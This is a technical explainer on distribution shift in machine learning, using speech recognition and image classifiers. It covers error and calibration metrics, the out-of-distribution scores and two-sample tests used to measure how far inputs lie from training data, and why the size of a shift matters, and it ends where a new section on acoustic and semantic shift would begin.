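# Detecting and adapting to the degree of distribution shift in deployed AI systems

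## What distribution shift is and why its size matters

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it processes in use. For example, suppose engineers train an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, which turns speech into text, on recordings of Americans reading aloud in quiet rooms. It transcribes similar recordings almost without error, but when a customer from Glasgow talks to it in a café, it gets many words wrong. The system also gives each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability that the word is right. Many of the wrong words get high scores, so someone reading the transcript can't rely on the scores to find the errors.

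How much performance drops depends on how different the café sounds from the quiet room. A humming fridge might make the system miss a word here and there, while a brass band might make it miss nearly all of them. This motivates the idea that a deployed system should estimate the size of the difference and adapt in proportion, instead of only checking whether one exists.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. In speech, x is a stretch of audio and y is the correct transcript. The training examples come from a distribution p₀(x, y), and the examples in deployment come from another, p\*(x, y). Any such joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

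p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students have learned, sorts shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. The standard example in speech recognition is café noise, which changes the audio a system receives but not the correct transcript of any given clip.

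In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. If a speech recogniser trained on readings of novels is used in a kitchen, the words "timer" and "stop" will come up far more often than they did in training, but each word will sound the same.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, a law firm may want transcripts to include every "um", though the training transcripts left them out, so the same audio now has a different correct transcript. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news article that counts as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

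An accent can be a concept shift or a covariate shift, depending on what the input x is. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like "pin" to an American. If x is a single word, the same sound has different correct transcripts in Auckland and Chicago, so the accent is a concept shift. If x is a full minute of speech, the rest of the minute reveals the accent and the correct transcript is fixed, so the shift is covariate. Real deployments mix kinds of shift, and recent theory, such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), tries to measure the size of each part.

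### Counting errors and checking confidence

Speech researchers measure accuracy by word error rate (WER). They line up the recogniser's output with what the speaker said and count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, then divide by the number N of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please turn the heating down in the back bedroom tonight" and the system outputs "please turn the eating down in back bedroom for tonight". The system replaced "heating" with "eating", dropped a "the" and added a "for". That is three errors in ten spoken words, a WER of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, a bad enough transcript can have a WER above 100%.

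*Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports an early comparison of human error rates with those of a speech recogniser, which the Chinese company Baidu trained on about 12,000 hours of English speech. The figures are out of date, but they show the pattern well.

| Test recordings | *Deep Speech 2*, WER % | Human transcribers, WER % |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
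| British, Irish and other Commonwealth accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Continental European accents | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| News sentences, quiet | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| The same sentences, real background noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| The same sentences, simulated noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The last three rows are the cleanest evidence, because the sentences stay the same and only the surroundings change. In quiet surroundings, the machine and the people do equally well. On a bus or in a street, the machine's error rate goes up 6.5 times and the people's 3.4 times. The human error rates are slightly too low, because two paid workers transcribed each clip and the researchers kept the better attempt. Most of the workers lived in the United States, so Indian English was probably a large shift for them too, which may be why they did no better than the machine on it.

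WER says nothing about confidence. For that, the relevant property is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, put it simply: when a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, it should be correct about 80% of the time. The usual summary number is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by its share of the predictions:

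ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If a recogniser gives 50 words a confidence of 0.9 and another 50 a confidence of 0.6, and gets 30 right in each group, its accuracy is 0.6 in both. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.3 and 0, and the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.15.

### The 2016 problem statement

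Within AI safety, the question goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five ways that machine learning systems could cause accidents and discusses distribution shift in its seventh section. Dario Amodei, the first author, had met the problem while building speech systems at Baidu. In an interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), he recalled that recognisers trained on unaccented American speakers with a clean background did very well on such speech but terribly on accented or noisy speech. He wanted a way to detect unfamiliar inputs and also to remedy the situation.

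*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a developer who has plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p\*. The developer wants a model that often performs well on p\* and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A model can do either without the other. For example, a recogniser that outputs gibberish and gives every word a confidence of 0.02 fails at its task, but its low confidence correctly indicates unreliable output.

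Amodei and colleagues proposed training a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it gives well-calibrated results, "if not necessarily good results", on other test sets such as noisy and accented speech, without getting worse on the original data. More broadly, they wanted models that could estimate or bound their own performance on any new distribution. They added that such an estimate might also let one adapt the model to the new situation. They spent only one sentence on this and gave no method, but it is the whole idea of adapting to the degree of a shift.

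The paper drew on older statistical work, including unsupervised risk estimation, which estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled inputs. This can work in principle even when the shift is so large that no good transcript is possible, because the estimator then only has to report a high error rate.

Importance weighting, another of the older tools, becomes less reliable as the shift grows. It estimates performance on p\* by counting each labelled training example p\*(x) / p₀(x) times. Suppose noisy clips make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the deployment data. Each noisy training clip then counts 50 times and each quiet one about half a time, so in a test on 1,000 labelled clips, ten clips determine half the result. If the training data contains no noisy clips, the method can't estimate performance on them. Amodei and colleagues point out that the variance of the estimate becomes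 very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p\* are close. The method also assumes covariate shift, an assumption they call untestable, because a test would need the right answers from deployment.

A decade later, Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, ran something close to the proposed experiment. Their recogniser was trained on clean audiobooks. On other clean audiobooks, it had a WER of 4.6%, and its raw word confidences had an ECE of 1.67%. On recordings that American volunteers made for a public speech collection, the WER was 45.8% and the ECE 23.84%. The volunteers also read different kinds of text, so sound explains only part of the difference. The ECE also ignores deleted words, because they have no confidence score, so a recogniser that drops half a sentence can look perfectly calibrated on the other half.

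On the new recordings, the raw scores partly preserved the ordering of correct and wrong words, but their scale had gone wrong. A randomly chosen correct word still outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, against 93% on the audiobooks. Jia and Van hamme tried to correct the scale with a small add-on model that predicts whether each word is right. Training the add-on on audiobooks lowered the ECE on the volunteers' recordings only to 18.62%. The ECE fell to 2.27% when they trained it on 20,000 labelled recordings from the volunteers, leaving the recogniser unchanged. So the repair works if you have labelled data from deployment, which is unavailable in the 2016 setting.

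Huo and colleagues varied the size of the shift directly. They took 400 sentences, mixed each with speech-like noise at 29 levels, and ran them through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser. The scale is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB): at 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power. Whisper's ECE stayed near 0.04 from +10 dB down to −5 dB. It then rose to 0.06, to 0.11 below −10 dB, and to 0.24 below −15 dB, where more than a fifth of all the words and word fragments in the output were wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The WER had started climbing steeply much earlier, at around 0 dB. There is therefore a band of moderate noise in which Whisper makes many more mistakes but its confidence still reflects them, and a band of heavy noise in which that link breaks. (The noise was synthetic and the researchers removed obvious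 inventions from the output before scoring, so a real bar may well be worse.)

Huo and colleagues' attempts at a correction give mixed evidence on whether measuring the shift helps. A correction trained on heavy noise reduced the ECE in that range from 0.086 to 0.036, but doubled it between −5 and 0 dB, from 0.038 to 0.076. A remedy for a large shift did harm at a moderate one, which is a good reason to want to know the size. But when they chose a correction for each known noise level, the ECE in heavy noise barely moved, from 0.086 to 0.082. Giving their better method the true noise level as an extra input brought only small and inconsistent gains. They suspect that the audio features already carried that information. If so, the size of the shift matters, but measuring it separately may be redundant when the correction can infer the noise level from the recording.

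### Why a yes-or-no alarm may be too little

Most research on unfamiliar inputs has focused on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. A yes-or-no answer is too coarse because almost every real input differs somewhat from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls distribution shifts "the norm rather than the exception" and gives new accents in speech recognition as one example.

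*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines how often a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed to make this likely is roughly 2^(d/2) / d. At d = 100 that is already about eleven trillion, and one second of audio at a common sampling rate has 16,000 dimensions. In practice, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull, even when they come from the same distribution as the training data, yet models often do well on them. A monitor that flagged every input outside the hull would therefore flag almost everything and would not help detect errors.

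The threshold can be set higher so that only large shifts trigger the alarm, and a single threshold would be enough if performance dropped sharply at one point. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and found that the accuracy of five image classifiers mostly declined gradually, with no common point where it dropped sharply. The type of damage mattered as well as the amount. Many small patches hurt the classifiers more than one big patch covering about the same area, so measuring only the number of hidden pixels would have missed the difference. Whisper's calibration comes closer to having a sharp drop, somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. An alarm set there would catch much of the worst overconfidence, but it would not go off in the moderate noise where the transcripts were already getting worse.

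Lohn's more practical objection is that an alarm is useful when there is a safe fallback, but a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. The car has to choose what to do, so it needs an estimate of how unreliable its perception has become. Lohn suggests that certifiers could use grades, from in-distribution to "very far OOD". For each grade, they would set an acceptable failure rate and estimate how often the system will encounter conditions of that grade.

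A system that responds to the degree of shift would need four steps: measure the shift, predict the errors it will cause, adapt, and respond to whatever error remains. In the café, the recogniser might measure the noise at −3 dB and the accent as some distance from its training speakers. From past tests at similar distances, it might predict that one word in four will be wrong. It could then adapt to the speaker, lowering the predicted error rate to one in ten, and ask the customer to repeat the account number but not the small talk. These numbers are invented, but the later steps do depend on the earlier ones. If the measured distance doesn't track errors, the prediction is worthless, and a poor prediction leads the system to adapt when it should have left things alone, or to print the account number when it should have asked the customer to repeat it.

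The main opposing view is that measuring the shift is unnecessary, because if a system is trained on enough speakers, rooms and microphones, hardly anything a customer does will be far from the training data. *Deep Speech 2* gave this view early support by showing that word error rate on noisy speech fell from 51% to 14% as the training data grew a hundredfold.

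## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

An engineer can measure how far a single café recording, or a whole week of them, lies from the training data. For a single recording, the usual measure is a score, a number calculated from the recording using the trained model. For a week of recordings, it is the distance between that week's distribution and the training distribution, estimated from a sample of each. A week of data can reveal a shift too small to notice in any single recording, but a customer who needs a transcript immediately can't wait for a week of data.

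Most of the research uses image classifiers. A classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called features, in its next-to-last layer. It then uses z to calculate one number fⱼ(x), called a logit, for each category j in its training data. Speech recognisers have features and logits too, with words or word fragments as the categories.

Researchers compare scores by testing them on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

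### Scores for a single input

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the score is the largest of them:

p(j | x) = exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

A low maximum class probability suggests that an input is unfamiliar. This score needs no extra computation, since the classifier already calculates the probabilities, but it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 7) and (4, 1) both give a maximum of 95%, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case.

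The energy score keeps the strength of the response:

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The score is 10.05 for the strong response and 4.05 for the weak one, and a low score is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Its weakness is that ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. How well that level indicates familiarity therefore varies from network to network.

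Mahalanobis distance works on the features. One calculates the average feature vector μⱼ of each training category and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest average, in units of the training data's own spread:

D(x) = minⱼ √[ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μⱼ) ]

Suppose a recogniser had only two features, loudness and pitch, each measured in standard deviations from the training average. People who speak up tend to raise their pitch, so let the correlation be 0.8. With one category centred on (0, 0), Σ has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8s off it. Its determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and inverting it gives the squared distance of a point (a, b):

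D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

A loud, high voice at (2, 2) has D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so D = 2.1. A loud, deep voice at (2, −2) has D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so D = 6.3. Both are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre, but D is three times as large for the deep voice because it breaks the usual pattern.

Σ is hard to estimate with real features. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) used 768 features and a collection of skin-lesion images whose rarest category had 80 examples. A covariance matrix estimated from 80 points in 768 dimensions has no inverse. Pooling the categories avoids this problem but requires assuming that they all have the same covariance.

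The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance is the distance from a new input to its k-th closest training example, measured between their features. It makes no assumption about the shape of the training distribution, but it requires a lot of storage and searching because the features of the training examples must be kept and compared with each new input. It also treats every feature as equally important, and it makes familiar but rare inputs look far away. For example, a speaker with a rare accent has few neighbours even if that speaker was in the training data.

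Generative likelihood doesn't need a classifier. It uses a model trained on whole inputs, which assigns a probability density p(x) to any image or recording, and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. It has the strangest failure of the scores, which needs a separate discussion, even though it sounds the most principled.

Three papers each compare some of these scores on the same networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses two modern networks, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) also uses ImageNet, but its unfamiliar inputs include corrupted photographs.

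| Average AUROC, % | Stoica and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Stoica and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Hassan and colleagues, Swin-B | Hassan and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | Jaziri and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.7 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 74.3 | 50.2 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 81.5 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 50.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.7 | 68.5 | – | – | 64.0 |
| kNN | 93.1 | 82.9 | 87.0 | – | – |

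(The kNN figure for CIFAR-10 is the mean of the four results that Stoica and colleagues list. Their own average column has 89.2, apparently a slip.)

The test sets differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The ranking of the scores changes from column to column. Energy is 19 points worse than maximum softmax on Swin-B and 13 points better on ConvNeXt-B. Mahalanobis distance comes last on CIFAR-100 and first in the ImageNet test of Jaziri and colleagues, where the other two scores perform at chance. An engineer can't assume that a score that did well in a published test will work on a different network.

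Stoica and colleagues also proposed a distance based on how much an input's features would have to change for the classifier to switch to another category, averaged over all the other categories. Unfamiliar inputs tend to need smaller changes. One version of the score reached 97.1% on CIFAR-100, well above every method in the table, but 91.3% on CIFAR-10, below kNN.

AUROC measures how well a score separates in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones, but a system that adapts in proportion to the shift needs a score that grows with it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long (2024) graded test images by how far their meaning had moved from the training categories. Most detectors performed significantly better as that distance grew, so their scores carry some information about the degree of shift, though several also reacted to large changes in appearance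 alone.

### Distances between two sets of inputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how alike inputs are within each set to how alike they are across the sets. One first chooses a similarity function k, often k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then, with x and x′ drawn from training and y and y′ from deployment,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

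If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. To test whether a value above zero could be due to chance, one pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

Suppose each recording has a single feature, distributed as a bell curve N(0, 1) in training and N(d, 1) in deployment, so d is the shift in standard deviations. The formula then gives MMD² = (2/√3)(1 − exp(−d²/6)). This rises from 0.18 at d = 1 to 0.90 at d = 3 and 1.14 at d = 5, close to its upper limit of about 1.15. With this similarity function, MMD is therefore nearly the same for a large shift as for an enormous one. A function that falls off more slowly raises the limit but makes small shifts harder to detect.

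The classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. It labels each input by the set it came from, trains the classifier on part of the combined data, and measures accuracy on the rest. If the sets are the same size and the distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. In the bell-curve example, the best classifier puts its boundary at d/2 and gets 69% right when d = 1. The classifier can be a neural network for raw audio or images, where a simple similarity function is not very informative.

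These tests need more inputs to detect smaller shifts. Suppose a test should give a false alarm 5% of the time and catch a real shift 80% of the time. For the single feature above, MMD then needs about 20 inputs from each set at d = 1 and about 2,000 at d = 0.1, since the number grows roughly as 1/d². The classifier test needs about 40 held-out inputs in total at d = 1 and about 3,900 at d = 0.1, plus enough others to train the classifier. These are best cases because they assume one feature and independent inputs. A minute of speech contains thousands of short frames, but neighbouring frames are so alike that they count as far fewer independent inputs.

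The classifier could perfectly separate the two sets by detecting a faint hum from a new microphone, even if the hum changed none of the transcripts. Distances between sets measure how much the inputs differ, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the system performs worse.

### What a large shift does to reweighting

The same two bell curves show how fast importance weighting loses its value as a shift grows. Here the weight p\*(x) / p₀(x) of a training example is

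w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

The weights average 1 over the training data. Their average square, called the second moment, determines how noisy the estimate will be:

E[w²] = E[exp(2dx − d²)] = exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²)

Dividing the number of training examples by this gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of unweighted deployment examples needed for an equally precise estimate.

| Shift d | MMD² | Best classifier accuracy | Second moment of weights | What 10,000 examples are worth |
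|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 69% | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 84% | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 93% | 8,103 | 1.2 |

At d = 3, half of all deployment inputs lie above 3, but only about 13 or 14 of the 10,000 training examples are expected to. A yes-or-no alarm would go off at both d = 1 and d = 3. Reweighting is a sensible response at d = 1, but it is useless at d = 3, where the engineer has to collect new labels or adapt the model some other way.

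Calculating the effective sample size from the actual weights usually gives a higher figure. At d = 3, the second moment of the weights comes mostly from inputs near x = 6, and a sample of 10,000 will almost never contain one. The calculation therefore overstates the effective sample size most when the method is failing worst.

With several features, d² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. If the features are independent, this is the sum of their squared shifts. A hundred features each moving by 0.3 standard deviations give d² = 9, the same as a single feature moving by three, so a shift that is hard to see in any one feature can still make reweighting unworkable.

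### Why likelihood can rank unfamiliar images as more familiar

Deep generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, assign higher likelihoods to house numbers from Google Street View and to handwritten digits than to CIFAR-10 photographs. One would expect them to assign lower likelihoods to images unlike their training data. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes this result as widely replicated.

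Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the models' estimation errors, while others think the likelihood mostly reflects low-level properties, such as smoothness, that different image collections share. The likelihood does correlate strongly with an image's compressed file size, and simpler images get higher likelihoods.

A third explanation is that in high dimensions, a point can have high density without resembling a typical sample. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A point made of that many independent draws from N(0, 1) nearly always lies about √3072 ≈ 55 from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

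Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The central point is very unusual in its distance from the centre, but the average of its 3,072 numbers is ordinary, because that average is close to zero for nearly every sample.

Density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the power of the training recordings is spread evenly between 1 and 100 units, so that a recording with power 2 and one with power 90 have the same density. Decibels are logarithmic, so the ranges from 1 to 2 units and from 50 to 100 units both span about 3 dB, although the second contains 50 times as many recordings. Measured in decibels, the recording with power 90 therefore has 45 times the density of the one with power 2. The recordings haven't changed, so we can't tell from density alone which of them is less like the training data.

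The ratio p\*(x) / p₀(x) doesn't have this problem, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, argue that such a ratio is the principled score rather than a patch for density. Li and colleagues show the difference with training data from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar data from N(2, 1). A perfect model of the training data flags inputs far from 0 on either side, including those around −2, which almost certainly came from the training distribution. Its AUROC is 0.855. The ratio flags only large values of x and has an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible.

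Calculating the ratio requires p\*, which is unknown when only a single input is available. Collecting a week of deployment data before judging the inputs makes it possible to estimate the ratio with the classifier from the two-sample test. If the classifier was trained on equally large sets of training and deployment inputs and gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is c / (1 − c).

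Li and colleagues also found that a model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They modelled an ImageNet network's features as one Gaussian distribution per category, which amounts to using Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a spherical one, which has equal variance in every direction. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as they did this, even though the fit to the training data steadily worsened.

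Bomatter and colleagues think generative models can still detect unfamiliar images if the score is based on something other than the likelihood. Their model, a continuous normalising flow, learns a reversible path between random noise and images. Following the path backwards turns an image into 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from N(0, 1) if the image resembles the training data. One statistic checks whether the numbers follow that distribution, another checks whether they contain repeating patterns, and the score is whichever result is more abnormal. The false alarm rate can be set using only familiar images. In their tests on three image collections, the score consistently beat the likelihood and two corrected versions of it.

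That is encouraging, although using those two statistics is again a choice about what to measure. The same paper also shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on how images are resized. An earlier detector separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them, but only 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead.

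### When the features leave out the difference

Li and colleagues' main argument is about scores built on classifiers, which include every score above except likelihood. A classifier learns whatever features help it separate its training categories. If an unfamiliar input's features overlap with those of a familiar category, no formula applied to the features can tell the two apart.

Their clearest example is a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy after being trained on those three classes. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because nothing in training had required the network to separate the two animals. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

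To measure how common this is, they took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images: new object categories, close-ups of textures, and plants and animals. For each pair they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier that sees the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and learns to separate them. A real detector never has those unfamiliar examples, so the oracle's score stands for the best one could hope to get from the features. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't separate the images cleanly. (It draws only flat boundaries, so a more flexible oracle might do somewhat better, and the error that they call irreducible is strictly an upper estimate.)

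A second loss comes from features that carry no useful information but still add to the distance. The researchers reduced the features to their main directions of variation, calculated from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept whichever number of directions from 32 to 256 worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed almost all of the reducible gap for the two transformer networks. But the best directions depend on the kind of unfamiliar image to be detected. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with new object categories made it significantly worse at detecting textures and plants and animals.

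Softmax scores can also be low for familiar images, because a classifier can be unsure which label fits. Many ImageNet photographs get a low maximum probability because they show several objects, such as a desk and a chair. Li and colleagues found that maximum probability separated such photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and the three collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

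Performance improves slowly as models get larger. With the largest network tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle still scored more than five points below perfect on new object categories.

The argument is convincing for new categories, but less clearly so for shifts in sound. If background noise doesn't change a speech recogniser's features, the transcript may well be fine, and a score that misses the noise does no harm. Missing the dogs is worse, because the network classifies them as cats and the score doesn't reveal the mistake.

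### Replies and follow-up work

Later papers have mostly extended the criticism. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for it. If every training image were a medical scan, a feature meaning "this is a medical scan" would always have the same value and wouldn't help tell one diagnosis from another. They prove that ideal training on a single domain discards such information completely. In one of their experiments, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

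By the same reasoning, a speech recogniser trained only on recordings from quiet rooms gains little from a feature that encodes how noisy the audio is. Whisper was trained on much more varied audio, which may be why Huo and colleagues suspected that its features already encode the noise level.

Balachandran (2026) presents *Decodable but Not Detectable* as complementary to the criticism, showing that some dramatic detector failures are faults of the benchmark. A detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing, because the test treated memos as the unfamiliar category even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's own reference data contained them. After he removed memos from training, the same detector scored 0.911. He then checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets for the same fault, and his test flagged only one, which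 he considers naturally hard.

With the mistake corrected, the detectors still scored below an oracle in all 19 of his settings. This is the pattern Li and colleagues describe, but the gap was large for some unfamiliar categories and small for others. On memos, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the oracle 0.985, a difference few users would notice. On newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the oracle reached 0.882.

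Hassan and colleagues show that part of the lost information can be recovered without retraining the network. Just before the final layer, image networks usually average each feature over all positions in the picture. A feature that responds strongly in one corner can then have the same average as one that responds weakly everywhere. The researchers added the standard deviation across positions to the average. For kNN on Swin-B, this raised the AUROC from 87.0% to 91.6% and cut the share of unfamiliar images classified as familiar from 69% to 37%. At least some detection failures therefore come from how detectors use the network's features.

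Lee and Kang ask how much a score would change if the engineer had happened to collect different reference data. Their answer, for the distance to the nearest category average, is approximately

instability ≈ σ / √n

Here n is the number of reference examples in the nearest category, and σ is that category's spread in the direction of the new input. In the skin-lesion data, the largest category had 4,693 examples and the smallest had 80. If both had the same spread, the scores of inputs assigned to the smallest category would be √(4693/80) ≈ 7.7 times as unstable as those of inputs assigned to the largest.

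This instability matters when a score is near the alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and an input scores 12. Another draw of reference data would bring the score below 10 about 2% of the time if the instability is 1, and 31% of the time if it is 4.

Lee and Kang tested 11 scores, and for 9 of them, including softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and kNN, the most distant inputs had the most reproducible values. This is because distant inputs tend to lie in directions in which the training data vary little. Using one of these scores to choose which verdicts to withhold as unreliable worked worse than choosing at random. A reproducible distance can still be wrong, but a system that adapts in proportion to distance should have an error bar on that distance. The error bar will tend to be widest for speakers whose accents are rare in the reference data.

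### Describing a shift instead of flagging it

In the voice example, a loud, deep voice at (2, −2) and a quiet, high one at (−2, 2) have the same Mahalanobis distance, 6.3, but might need opposite corrections. Jaziri and colleagues prove more generally that, for practically any score that reduces an input to one number, different distributions can produce identical scores. In their histograms, several scores separated CIFAR-10 photographs from flipped photographs, partly blacked-out ones, butterflies and handwritten digits, but the scores of these unfamiliar groups overlapped heavily with one another.

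DISC is a proposed profile of many numbers, computed with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. The procedure adds a little noise to the new image, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the noisy version in several ways, including pixel by pixel, by local structure and by texture. It then repeats this with increasing amounts of noise. Light noise erases only fine detail, so the model's repairs show whether that detail is unusual, while heavy noise erases everything except the overall layout. The comparisons across noise levels form a trajectory that can differ between kinds of shift.

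The DISC profile isn't always better at detecting that a shift has occurred. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.842 for Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage is in identifying the kind of shift. A small network trained on labelled examples of five shifts from ImageNet identified the right one 62% of the time from the DISC profile, compared with 19% from Mahalanobis distance and 34% from ten ordinary scores combined. On CIFAR-10, however, the combined scores, which take little compute, were about as informative as the diffusion-based DISC profile, with 70.8% accuracy compared with 71.3%.

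The 62% figure depends on having labelled examples of each shift. Without labels, grouping the profiles by similarity matched the true kinds 48% of the time. DISC also has to run the diffusion model at many noise levels for each input, which might be too slow for someone waiting for a transcript. Reporting several distances is useful for adapting in proportion to the shift, because a system could correct for heavy noise without also correcting for an accent that the speaker doesn't have.

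### When the training data are vast or secret

All of these measurements compare an input with a reference distribution, which is obvious for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 but not for a general-purpose language model. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution text, gives three reasons. Companies keep the training data secret. The data are also so broad that it is hard to find anything clearly outside them. Finally, the models are trained in several phases, typically first on a very large collection of text and then on much smaller sets of instructions and preferred answers, so it is unclear which phase should define "familiar".

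An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much an input's distance from the training data can depend on which training phase is used for comparison. Some of their networks were trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and then on the standard 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar test images came from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably seen them or very similar ones. The networks were unusually good at flagging these images as unfamiliar, because the first phase had given them features for the extra categories and the second had defined those categories as outside the task. The images were therefore close to the first phase's training data but far from the second's.

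A language model's own likelihood for a text is not a sufficient measure of how far that text lies from the training data. After tuning on preferred answers, the model no longer estimates the density of any particular dataset. Even a perfect density estimate would reflect differences in frequency that may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that estimates density by breed would rate a typical dog as a hundred times more unusual than a typical cat. That difference is irrelevant if the purpose is to detect things that aren't animals, so someone has to decide which differences matter before a distance can be meaningful.

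Deployers who don't have a model's training data can instead measure distance from a reference set they collect themselves. OpenAI hasn't released the recordings it used to train Whisper, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far a Glaswegian customer's speech lies from them. But a café chain could collect a few hundred recordings with correct transcripts, measure Whisper's word error rate on them, and then measure each new customer's distance from that set. A large distance would mean that the chain has no test results for similar speech. Whisper might still transcribe it perfectly if its training data included thousands of similar speakers. A set of a few hundred recordings will also contain only a handful from any one accent, so the distances will be least certain for customers whose accents have the fewest recordings.

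## Acoustic shift and semantic shift

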